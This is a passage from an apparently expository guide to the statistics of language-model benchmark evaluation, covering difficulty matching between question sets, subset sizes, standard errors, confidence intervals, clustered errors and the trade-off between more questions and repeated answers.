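The same reasoning gives a limit on how much one model's score can change between sets. If the model's success rate falls by at most 15 points for each tenth of the difficulty scale, its scores on two sets a distance of 0.02 apart can differ by at most 3 points.

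These guarantees assume that a model's success rate depends only on difficulty. This assumption fails for Model C, which scored 100% on one of the pairs Q2 and Q4 or Q3 and Q5 and 0% on the other, even though the distance between the pairs is zero. Random variation in the answers also loosens the guarantees. For real runs, Sun and colleagues add a margin. With 500 questions and four answers each, it is 6 points at 95% confidence, which is too large for comparing models with similar accuracy.

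The theorem is also in some tension with the one-parameter IRT formula that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. Under that formula, the more able of two models has the higher chance of answering each question correctly, so no mix of difficulties could reverse their order. A reversal can happen only if one model is better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. The distance is still a useful warning, but the evaluator has to look at the models' results by difficulty to see whether a reversal is likely.

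Sun and colleagues' other measure is the largest gap, the widest stretch of the difficulty scale that contains no questions. In the invented table, it runs from a failure rate of 0.5 to 1. A model could improve at questions with failure rates between 0.6 and 0.9 without its score changing. They proved that if an improvement covers a stretch no wider than the largest gap, it can go undetected however often the evaluator repeats the benchmark. If the stretch is wider, enough repeats will reveal the improvement. An undetected improvement of this kind is a worst case, since real improvements usually extend to somewhat easier and harder questions.

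### Gaps in 25 benchmarks and how to fill them

Sun and colleagues calculated both measures for 25 benchmarks. They had no second set to compare, so they measured each benchmark's distance from a perfectly even spread of difficulty. Ten benchmarks had a distance of 0.10 or more, so their questions' difficulties would have to shift by at least a tenth of the scale on average to be evenly spread. The largest distance was 0.178, for ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Most of these had few questions, but the coding benchmark HumanEval has 164 questions and a gap of 0.165.

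An uneven spread is a problem only if the evaluator wanted an even one. These distances also don't show whether two benchmarks are equally hard, because Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's difficulties separately to run from 0 to 1. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, have similar distances from an even spread (0.077, 0.079 and 0.085), but one edition could still be much harder than another. To compare two sets, an evaluator has to estimate all the difficulties in one analysis and keep them on one scale.

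To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, which rewrites existing questions. It works like this:

1. Take the middle of a gap as the target difficulty, and find the four questions closest to it.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each one into four new questions of the target difficulty, with nearby questions and their difficulties as examples.
3. Discard questions whose answers another model judges to be wrong.
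4. Run the reference models on the remaining questions to measure their difficulty, and add them to the pool of examples.
5. Repeat for up to eight rounds, then keep the question closest to the target and have human experts check it.

The researchers added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, which shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed questions would have shrunk it by 35%, and rewriting random questions the same number of times shrank it by 18%. The chosen questions missed their target difficulty by only 0.005 on average. Fresh answers from the reference models would probably show larger misses, because BenchFill picks the best of many candidates using the same noisy measurements that it reports.

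In another test, the researchers trained a model to improve near a gap in each of the three AIME sets. The gains on the original 30-question sets were between 0.1 and 1.0 points, and none was significant. After the researchers added one BenchFill question to each set, the gains were between 2.4 and 3.7 points, and all three were significant. The test favored BenchFill, because the training targeted the same gap as the new question. It still shows that one well-placed question can change the measured gain on a set of 30, and that scores from before and after such an addition are not comparable.

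The same method could produce a replacement for a leaked question, with the leaked question's difficulty as the target.

### Question templates and puzzle generators

Some question sets are designed to be equally hard. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers, choosing number ranges meant to resemble those in GSM8K. They generated 50 variants of each question to make 50 sets of 100. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the generated sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data, and concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps instead of reasoning.

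The 50 generated sets are equally hard, at least on average, because the same program filled in the same templates. Llama 3 8B scored between about 69% and 81% on them. If it had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, we would expect its scores to span nearly 20 points across 50 sets of 100 questions. The actual range was smaller, about 12 points, because every set contains the same 100 underlying problems.

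The generated sets may not be as hard as the original. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that the paper's example template cannot produce the original question, which has 62 toys, because the template allows only 100 to 500. The post measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate the effect of the template's larger numbers. Compared with numbers like the original ones, they lowered the estimated chance of getting all the arithmetic right by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.8 points for Llama 3 8B. Two sets can therefore be almost equally hard for one model but differ more in difficulty for another.

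The post also found no significant difference between original and generated questions for 21 of the 25 models. A model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points on the 100 original questions alone, so the comparison could miss a difference of several points, and this result isn't evidence that the two sets are equally hard.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Their analysis accounted for the template that an original question shares with its 50 variants, and it found significant changes for eight models. They also compared the numbers in the two sets and found that the generated questions had larger ones, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim. After they controlled for this, half of the remaining significant results disappeared. Comparing the numbers requires no model runs, so anyone who builds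 templates should do it first.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on questions with an added detail that seemed relevant but was not meant to affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 65%. A 2026 retest, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, removed the questions whose answer keys were doubtful because the added detail might affect the answer, and most of the drop disappeared.

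*LPDS* (2026) starts from the same 100 templates and deliberately makes questions harder or easier while keeping their logic the same. It assumes that questions from the same template can differ in difficulty.

Puzzle generators are programs that produce new puzzles of a chosen size. As with templates, two sets made with the same settings match in difficulty on average, but individual puzzles of the same size can still differ. Sun and colleagues' data include puzzles that ask models to put three, five or seven objects in order. Within each size, models did worse on the easier of two puzzles in 23% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 6% on ZebraLogic, which mixes small and large puzzles. We would expect the higher rates if puzzles of one size are almost equally hard, because chance would then often decide which ones a model solves. But the rates could also mean that different models struggle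 with different puzzles, so an evaluator still needs to run reference models on a sample.

### Hidden sets that mirror public ones

A new set written by people can avoid the limits of templates, but it is harder to guarantee that it matches the original. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems that mirrors GSM8K. They told writers how many solution steps each problem should have, keeping the same proportions as in GSM8K. They then discarded 170 of the 1,375 problems that had passed quality checks, so that the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

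The researchers checked the result in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes with each set. These people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- They ran two models that were free of GSM8K training data, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found little difference.

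None of these checks could show that the two sets are equally hard to within a few points. Problems can look alike but differ in difficulty. If we treat the two timed sessions as independent, the 90% interval for the difference in solving speed runs from about 9% slower on GSM1k to 23% faster. Models as weak as GPT-2 probably solve so few of these problems that they would score close to zero on a harder set too.

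The main experiment provides better evidence. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. But the strongest models scored about the same on both sets, and the Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. If the new problems were harder, we would expect these models to lose points too. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that leaked questions caused part of the difference. The researchers still describe the two sets as highly similar rather than identically distributed.

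ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) designed it partly because its predecessor's public evaluation set was easier than the private one. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and calculated the share of people who solved each one. They then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human success rates differed by no more than 1 percentage point.

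The sets probably match less closely than that. Only 2 to 10 people attempted each puzzle, and the researchers used the same results to form the sets and to compare them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private and private sets have 120 puzzles each. If about six people attempted each puzzle and 75% succeeded, the 90% interval for the difference between two such sets extends nearly 4 points to each side. The 1-point limit also applies only to people's average scores. Models could not provide a useful check at the time because the best one scored 3% on the semi-private set.

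Later systems score high enough to test whether the public and semi-private sets are equally hard. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a system that scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. With about 120 puzzles in each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to 12 points. The semi-private run also cost twice as much per puzzle, so the conditions may not have been identical. Land advises caution in comparing the two scores, and one system provides little evidence about whether the sets match. The benchmark's makers could learn much more by publishing both scores for dozens of systems.

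The next version no longer matches the sets for difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes private sets that are deliberately harder than the public one, for both people and AI, and that contain different kinds of challenge. The public set demonstrates the format, and a score on it can't be used to estimate a score on the private sets.

### What to do when sets do not match

An evaluator can often correct for a difference in difficulty instead of writing new questions. The simplest way is to divide the benchmark into difficulty bands, such as easy and hard, calculate the model's accuracy in each, and average these accuracies, weighting each band by its share of the full benchmark. In the first section, Model B correctly answered every easy question and a third of the hard ones, and scored 73% on a subset with 60 easy and 40 hard questions. If half of the benchmark is easy, the reweighted score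 is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 33%, or 67%, which is its full-benchmark score.

Reweighting works only if the subset contains questions from every band, and it is imprecise when a band has few questions. Model B's reweighted score has a standard error of 3.7 points with 40 hard questions and 7.5 points with 10. Reweighting also does not correct for differences in difficulty within a band.

An evaluator with plenty of questions can instead drop some until the rest have the desired spread of difficulty. Sun and colleagues' method places target difficulties at regular intervals along the desired distribution and picks the closest unused question for each. They used it to make the spread of difficulty more even in eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing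 the same number of questions at random left it at about 0.90. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

Another remedy is to link the sets through shared questions. Suppose two groups of models answered different sets that share some questions, and the evaluator estimated IRT difficulties separately for each group. If the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the first analysis and −0.3 in the second, adding 0.5 to every difficulty and ability in the second puts both on the same scale. A shared question whose difficulty shifts much more or less than the others needs checking, since models in one group may have seen it in training.

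The link has its own error. If each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.4, the shift estimated from 20 shared questions has a standard error of 0.13, or about 3 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 200 shared questions.

Shared models can also provide the link, but there are usually few. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two versions of an estimate by the evaluation organization METR of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Across the seven models with results on both, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so multiplying old results by a constant would not convert them correctly, though the estimate of 2.3 is imprecise (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take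 about 31 shared models for this measure, and about 23 for a link between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro.

### Comparing models that answered different subsets

The last remedy is to compare models' abilities. If the questions' difficulties are already on one scale, IRT can estimate a model's ability from any subset and then predict its score on the full benchmark.

We can test these corrections on an invented benchmark. Half of its questions are easy, with difficulty −1, and half are hard, with difficulty 1. Model E has ability 1 and answers 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones. Model F has ability 0 and answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. The table gives the expected scores, with standard errors in points for the two corrected scores.

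| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True full-benchmark score | 69% | 50% |
| Plain average on its own subset | 58% | 64% |
| Average reweighted by difficulty | 69% (4.6) | 50% (5.5) |
| Score predicted from ability | 69% (3.8) | 50% (4.4) |

The plain averages rank the weaker model first, and both corrections restore the right order. Ability estimates are slightly more precise because they also use the IRT formula. Unlike reweighting, they work even when a model was given no easy questions, but the result then depends heavily on the formula. Suppose Model E makes careless mistakes and solves 80% of easy questions instead of the 88% that the formula predicts. Its true score is 65%, but an estimate based only on hard questions would still be 69%.

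In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) ran simulations in which systems took different parts of a test. In one, eight security products each faced some of six types of attack, with results for two-thirds of the combinations. The ranking by plain averages correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, and one product rose from third place to first because it had faced easier attacks. IRT recovered the true order. When every system took the whole test, plain averages did as well as IRT. The conditions were ideal for IRT, because Kang generated the results with the same formula that the analysis then fitted, and each result summarized hundreds of trials.

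Truong and colleagues tested the approach on real answers. For each dataset, they left one model out of the difficulty estimates and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. The plain averages were often far from the model's result on the full dataset. The ability estimates agreed with that result, although the researchers counted a method as reliable if the full result fell anywhere within the range of its estimates.

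They also tried linking an existing safety benchmark, AIR-Bench, to new questions written by a language model. They analyzed both sets together using answers from 27 models, then tested eight other models. The eight models' abilities on the old questions had a correlation of 0.81 with their abilities on the new ones. With only eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, so it is unclear how well the new questions could replace the old ones.

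## How many randomly drawn questions a score needs

Randomly drawn subsets have, on average, the same spread of difficulty as the full benchmark, so an evaluator doesn't have to match them for difficulty. A subset's score can still be wrong by chance, and the size of that error depends mainly on how many questions the subset has.

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model answers a share p of the benchmark's questions correctly. A randomly drawn question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its score therefore differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the total score on n questions has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n². The standard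 error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Questions run | Standard error, in points | Usual range of scores (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 57% to 83% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 61% to 79% |
| 250 | 2.9 | 64% to 76% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 66% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 67% to 73% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, where it is largest, and 3 points at 90%. Evaluators don't know the model's true accuracy, so they use the observed score to calculate the standard error.

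The formula holds for any mix of easy and hard questions. Fixing the number of questions drawn from each difficulty level, or averaging repeated answers to the same question, can reduce the error further (see the next section).

If questions can earn partial credit, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Miller points out that Llama 3's developers used the right-or-wrong formula for such scores too, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

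Many papers on small subsets report the average absolute error instead of the standard error. For random subsets, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the 95% margin is about two and a half times the average absolute error.

### Why the benchmark's size hardly matters

The standard error formula uses the number of questions run but not the number in the benchmark. At 70% accuracy, a score from 100 random questions has a standard error of 4.6 points whether the benchmark has 10,000 questions or a million.

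The benchmark's size begins to matter when the subset is a large share of it. After 400 of 500 questions, the evaluator lacks only the results on the last 100, a fifth of the full-benchmark score. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of questions in the benchmark. In this example, it reduces the error from 2.3 points to 1.0. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the correction reduces the standard error by only 5% when the subset is 10% of the benchmark, and by 29% when it is half.

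In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) ran six small open models on all 14,042 MMLU questions and calculated how far scores on random subsets fall from the full scores. The table compares their results, averaged over the six models, with the formula's 95% margins for the same models.

| Questions run | Margin without correction, in points | Margin with correction | Measured 95% error |
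|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.93 | 5.88 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 5,000 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For accuracy on questions of this kind in general, the evaluator should use the uncorrected error.

The percentage of a benchmark that an evaluator runs is therefore a poor guide to precision. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured the error of random subsets on 70 benchmarks. With 10% of the questions, the average error was 3.2 points on text benchmarks but 5.5 on agent benchmarks. A likely reason is that agent benchmarks tend to have fewer tasks, and 10% of 500 tasks is only 50.

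### Questions needed for a chosen margin

To find how many questions a given 95% margin requires, we can rearrange the formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

For a benchmark of N questions, the correction reduces this to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). At 70% accuracy, the approximate numbers are:

| 95% margin, in points | Very large benchmark | MMLU (14,042 questions) | Benchmark of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
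| ±10 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| ±5 | 320 | 320 | 200 |
| ±3 | 900 | 840 | 320 |
| ±2 | 2,020 | 1,760 | 400 |
| ±1 | 8,070 | 5,120 | 470 |

On a benchmark of 500 questions, estimating accuracy with a margin of error of 2 points requires running four-fifths of the questions, so the evaluator might as well run them all.

The calculation needs a value for p before the test. The score of an earlier version of the model is a reasonable guess. The safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest error and so requires about a fifth more questions than 70% would.

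### Small samples and scores near 0% or 100%

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works because averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem). The approximation is poor with few questions, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about one time in eight.

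The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error for that p instead of the one for the observed score. With s for the observed score and z for 1.96, its two ends are:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
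|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4% |

An alternative is a simple Bayesian interval, which treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. After the test, the accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of correct answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. In all four rows of the table, its ends are within half a percentage point of the Wilson interval's.

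Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these intervals in a simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of answers for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, was wider than necessary. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even with few questions.

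The 92.5% averages over models that include very weak and very strong ones, for which the usual interval does worst. The choice of interval makes little difference in the middle of the range, as the row for 70 of 100 shows. The simulation also favored the Bayesian interval, because the true accuracies came from the same even distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the usual one.

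Miller recommends the usual interval for evaluations with many questions, where all these methods give nearly the same result. The Wilson interval takes one line of code in standard software, so an evaluator can use it for any number of questions without deciding how many are enough for the usual interval.

### Several questions about the same passage

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 passages with five questions each, and the model answers all five correctly for 14 passages and none for the other six. It scores 70% on 100 questions, but four of the five questions about each passage add no information because their results always match the first. The standard error is therefore 10.2 points, the same as for 20 independent questions, instead of the 4.6 points for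 100 independent questions.

Real cases usually fall between this extreme and complete independence. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which covers the whole range:

1. Subtract the overall score from the score on each question.
2. Add up these differences within each passage.
3. Square each passage's total, add the squares, and take the square root.
4. Divide by the number of questions.

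In the example, the total is 1.5 for each of the 14 passages and −3.5 for each of the other six. The squares of these 20 totals add up to 105. The square root of 105 is 10.2, and dividing that by 100 gives 0.102, or 10.2 points.

Miller calculated clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the simple error was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.62 and the simple error was 0.86. The difference was small on RACE-H, another reading test, at 0.51 and 0.46.

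An evaluator needs the clustered error when drawing whole passages or estimating accuracy on new ones. An evaluator who draws individual questions at random and wants only the full-benchmark score doesn't need it, because the questions are then drawn without regard to their groups. A model's accuracy can differ by 40 points or more between MMLU's subjects, yet the simple formula predicted the errors Lin and colleagues reported almost exactly.

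Using few sources increases the standard error more when questions from the same source are more similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests a standard formula from survey research that multiplies the simple standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between a model's scores on two questions from the same source. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, whose questions come from templates, and repeatedly drew 100 questions from different numbers of templates. Each question's score was an average over 16 answers.

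| Templates × questions from each | Standard error, in points | How often the simple 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The correlation was about 0.74, so going from five questions per template to ten reduces the standard error by only about 2%, and an evaluator would do better to add templates. Sources matter less on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where the correlation was typically below 0.05. For 40 tasks, the standard error was 7.1 points when Qiu drew them from the whole benchmark and 9.0 points when they came from two repositories.

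The clustered standard error becomes unreliable when there are few sources, because it estimates from the sample how much sources differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole sources contained the true score 85% of the time when the sources were ten templates and 53% when they were two repositories.

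To fix this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the simple interval by the factor above. On subsets with few sources, this raised the success rate to between 93% and 98%. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those from ten for planning a SWE-bench evaluation. If the evaluator draws a large share of the sources, the planning calculation also needs a finite-population correction for sources. Leaving it out caused errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted effect of using fewer sources.

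### Finding a subset size by simulation

An evaluator who has a few models' results on every question can simulate the draw instead of using a formula. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, did this at the chip maker AMD, where a full run on a laptop-class chip can take tens of hours. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a few models, seven in the main experiment, on the full benchmark.
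2. Choose a subset size and draw 10,000 random subsets of that size.
3. For each subset, record the largest error among the seven models.
4. Find the value that 95% of these largest errors stay below.
5. Increase the size step by step, and stop at the first size where that value is less than 1 point lower than at the previous size.
6. Draw one random subset of the chosen size and use it for all later models.

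| Benchmark | Subset size | Simulated worst error (95% of draws stay below it), in points | Largest error of the seven models on the chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 250 of 541 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 400 of 1,319 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,500 of 12,032 | not reported | 1.5 |

The simulated errors are a better guide to what another evaluator should expect than the last column, which describes only one draw. The simple formula gives similar errors. For a single model with 70% accuracy, the corrected 95% margins are 4.2 points on IFEval, 3.7 on GSM8K and 2.2 on MMLU. Simulation is more useful for scores that aren't simple averages, or for finding the worst error across several models.

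The stopping rule depends on the step size. Das and colleagues increased the subset by 50 questions at a time on IFEval and by 500 on MMLU, and a larger step is more likely to lower the error by a full point. The rule also doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy. An evaluator who needs a 3-point limit can instead increase the subset until the simulated error falls below 3 points, which takes about 600 questions on GSM8K.

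The chosen subset sizes changed little when Das and colleagues repeated the procedure for every way of removing one to four of the seven models. The size stayed the same on MMLU and GSM8K, and changed by 50 questions in 11 of 98 cases on IFEval. We would expect this because the error of a random subset depends mainly on its size and the models' accuracy.

The subsets also gave accurate estimates for most models outside the original seven. The largest error was 2.3 points for four models that were larger or ran at reduced numerical precision. The exception was a heavily compressed version of Phi-4-mini, which scored 62.4% on all of IFEval but 54.2% on the subset. Das and colleagues attribute this 8.2-point error to the combination of compression and instruction-following tasks, but a random draw doesn't systematically favor or penalize any kind of model. The error is more than three times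 the standard error for a subset of this size, so it was either a very unlucky draw for that model or the result of something else, such as a difference between the two runs.

### One fixed subset or a fresh draw each time

The same formulas apply whether an evaluator reuses one random subset for every model or draws a new one for each, but the choice affects what happens to the error over many tests.

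Testing every model on the same subset makes comparisons more precise, because every model gets the same easy and hard questions. Suppose two versions of a model both have 70% accuracy, and on 10% of the questions one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points if both answer the same 100 questions, and about 6.5 points if 100 questions are drawn separately for each version.

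*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent at Meta whose developers test it repeatedly on a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours to run in full. The deployed system uses fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions, chosen to cover the range of difficulty, although choosing new questions for each run was more accurate at most sizes. With a fixed subset, developers know the workload in advance, can run the questions in parallel, and can see which answers changed between versions.

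The drawback is that an unusually easy or hard draw affects every model tested on it. If a subset of 100 questions is 5 points too easy, it will tend to overstate every model's score. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't average this error away. If the results of any two models have a correlation of ρ across questions, the average error over M models has a standard error √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) times that of one model. With a correlation of 0.4 and a single-model standard error of 4.6 points, the standard error of the average can't fall below 2.9 points, however many models the evaluator tests.

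BestRand reduces the error of a random draw by comparing many random subsets before any target model takes the test. It runs five other models on a random pool of questions four times the size of the intended subset, draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. With 10% of the questions, this reduced the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 points on text benchmarks and from 5.5 to 4.8 on agent benchmarks. The selection must not use the target model's own results, because an evaluator could then redraw until the model got the score they wanted.

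Developers can also tune a model to a fixed subset of questions, even without training on them. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores varied independently with a standard error of 2 points, that score would be 3.7 points too high on average. The real effect is usually smaller because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores don't vary independently.

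*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this effect by training 36,000 image and text classifiers, with each model's training settings chosen using either the test questions or separate data. Using the test questions raised scores on all five benchmarks, but often by less than other random variation did. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned the same way, but it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test with one that wasn't. The experiment used small classifiers and 30 settings per model, and luck can affect scores more on a subset of 100 questions than on a larger test set.

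Limiting what a leaderboard reveals may not be enough to prevent such tuning. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that if a benchmark lets users weight its several criteria as they like, it can leak information about its test questions in every round, even when it reports only the best scores so far.

For repeated development tests, a fixed subset is usually better, provided that the evaluator draws it at random. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses fixed subsets for all its models. For MMLU, it orders each subject's questions by applying a scrambling function to their identifiers and takes the first five, so no model's results can influence the choice. For IFEval, it uses the first 120 questions in the file. This is fair for comparing models on those 120 questions, but if the file's order is related to difficulty, the standard-error formula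 doesn't describe how far the score may be from the full-benchmark score.

She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark periodically and comparing the result with the subset's estimate to detect any persistent error. To guard against tuning to the first subset, the evaluator can also keep a second random subset that developers never use to choose between versions, and report the final score on it.

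## How differences in difficulty change the sampling error

The standard error formula in the previous section contains the model's accuracy and the number of questions, but not the questions' difficulty. This may be surprising, because it seems that an evaluator could use fewer questions if all of them were equally hard, since any few would represent the rest. We have to separate two sources of error to explain why the formula leaves out difficulty and when difficulty matters.

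### Differences between questions and randomness between answers

Let pᵢ be the model's success rate on question i, meaning the share of attempts it would get right if we asked it many times. The score we want is the average of these rates over all N questions in the benchmark. An evaluator who draws n questions and collects K answers to each makes two errors. The drawn questions may be easier or harder for the model than the rest, which contributes a variance of (1 − n/N)S²/n, where S² is the variance of the success rates. The answers are also partly random. The average of K answers to question i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K, and averaging over n questions divides this by n again. Adding the two parts gives:

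variance of the score = (1 − n/N) × S²/n + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (nK)

Miller gives the same split for questions drawn from an unlimited population, where the factor (1 − n/N) disappears.

The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. The model's accuracy is 60% on all three, and the evaluator draws 100 questions from each.

| Success rates on the 1,000 questions | Standard error with one answer each, in points | With ten answers each | With unlimited answers |
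|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 80% on half, 40% on the other half | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100% on 600 questions, 0% on 400 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With one answer per question, equal difficulty doesn't reduce the error. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the success rates, where p is the overall accuracy, so making the questions more alike moves variance from the first part of the formula to the second without removing any. The error in the last row is slightly smaller because the factor (1 − n/N) applies only to the first part. If the evaluator wants to estimate the accuracy of one particular full run and takes the subset's answers from that run, the error is 4.6 points on all three benchmarks.

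When questions are equally hard, repeating a question reduces the sampling error as much as asking a new one. On the first benchmark, 1,000 answers give a standard error of 1.5 points whether they come from 1,000 questions, from 100 questions asked ten times, or from ten questions asked a hundred times. The evaluator can therefore use fewer questions, but not fewer answers, without increasing the error. On the last benchmark, the model gets the same result every time it answers a given question, so only new questions reduce the error.

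"Equally hard" has to mean equally hard for the target model. Even if reference models fail every question at the same rate, the target may always solve some of the questions and never solve the others, as in the last row.

### More questions or more answers

If the total number of answers, nK, is fixed, the second part of the formula is fixed too. The first part shrinks as n grows, so the best plan is to ask as many different questions as possible, once each. On the second benchmark in the table, 1,000 answers give a standard error of 2.4 points with 100 questions asked ten times each, 1.5 with 500 asked twice, and 1.4 with all 1,000 asked once.

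Asking each question several times makes sense when no more questions are available, as can soon happen with a 30-question mathematics contest. Each extra answer helps less than the last. Averaging K answers per question removes 1 − 1/K of the variance caused by randomness in the model's answers, which is half with two answers and three quarters with four. In an example of Miller's, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions drawn from a very large benchmark would cut it by half.

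Repeats can also pay when each new question is expensive to write or set up. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculate the best number of answers per question for estimating accuracy on problems of this kind in general:

K = √(mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / S² × cost of a question / cost of an answer)

For the programming problems tested, the first ratio was about 0.28. With that ratio, the formula gives a K (the number of answers per problem) above 1 once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer. But K has to be a whole number, and two answers per problem are better than one only when a problem costs at least about seven times as much as an answer. The study used five answers per problem, which would be optimal if a problem cost 88 times as much as an answer.

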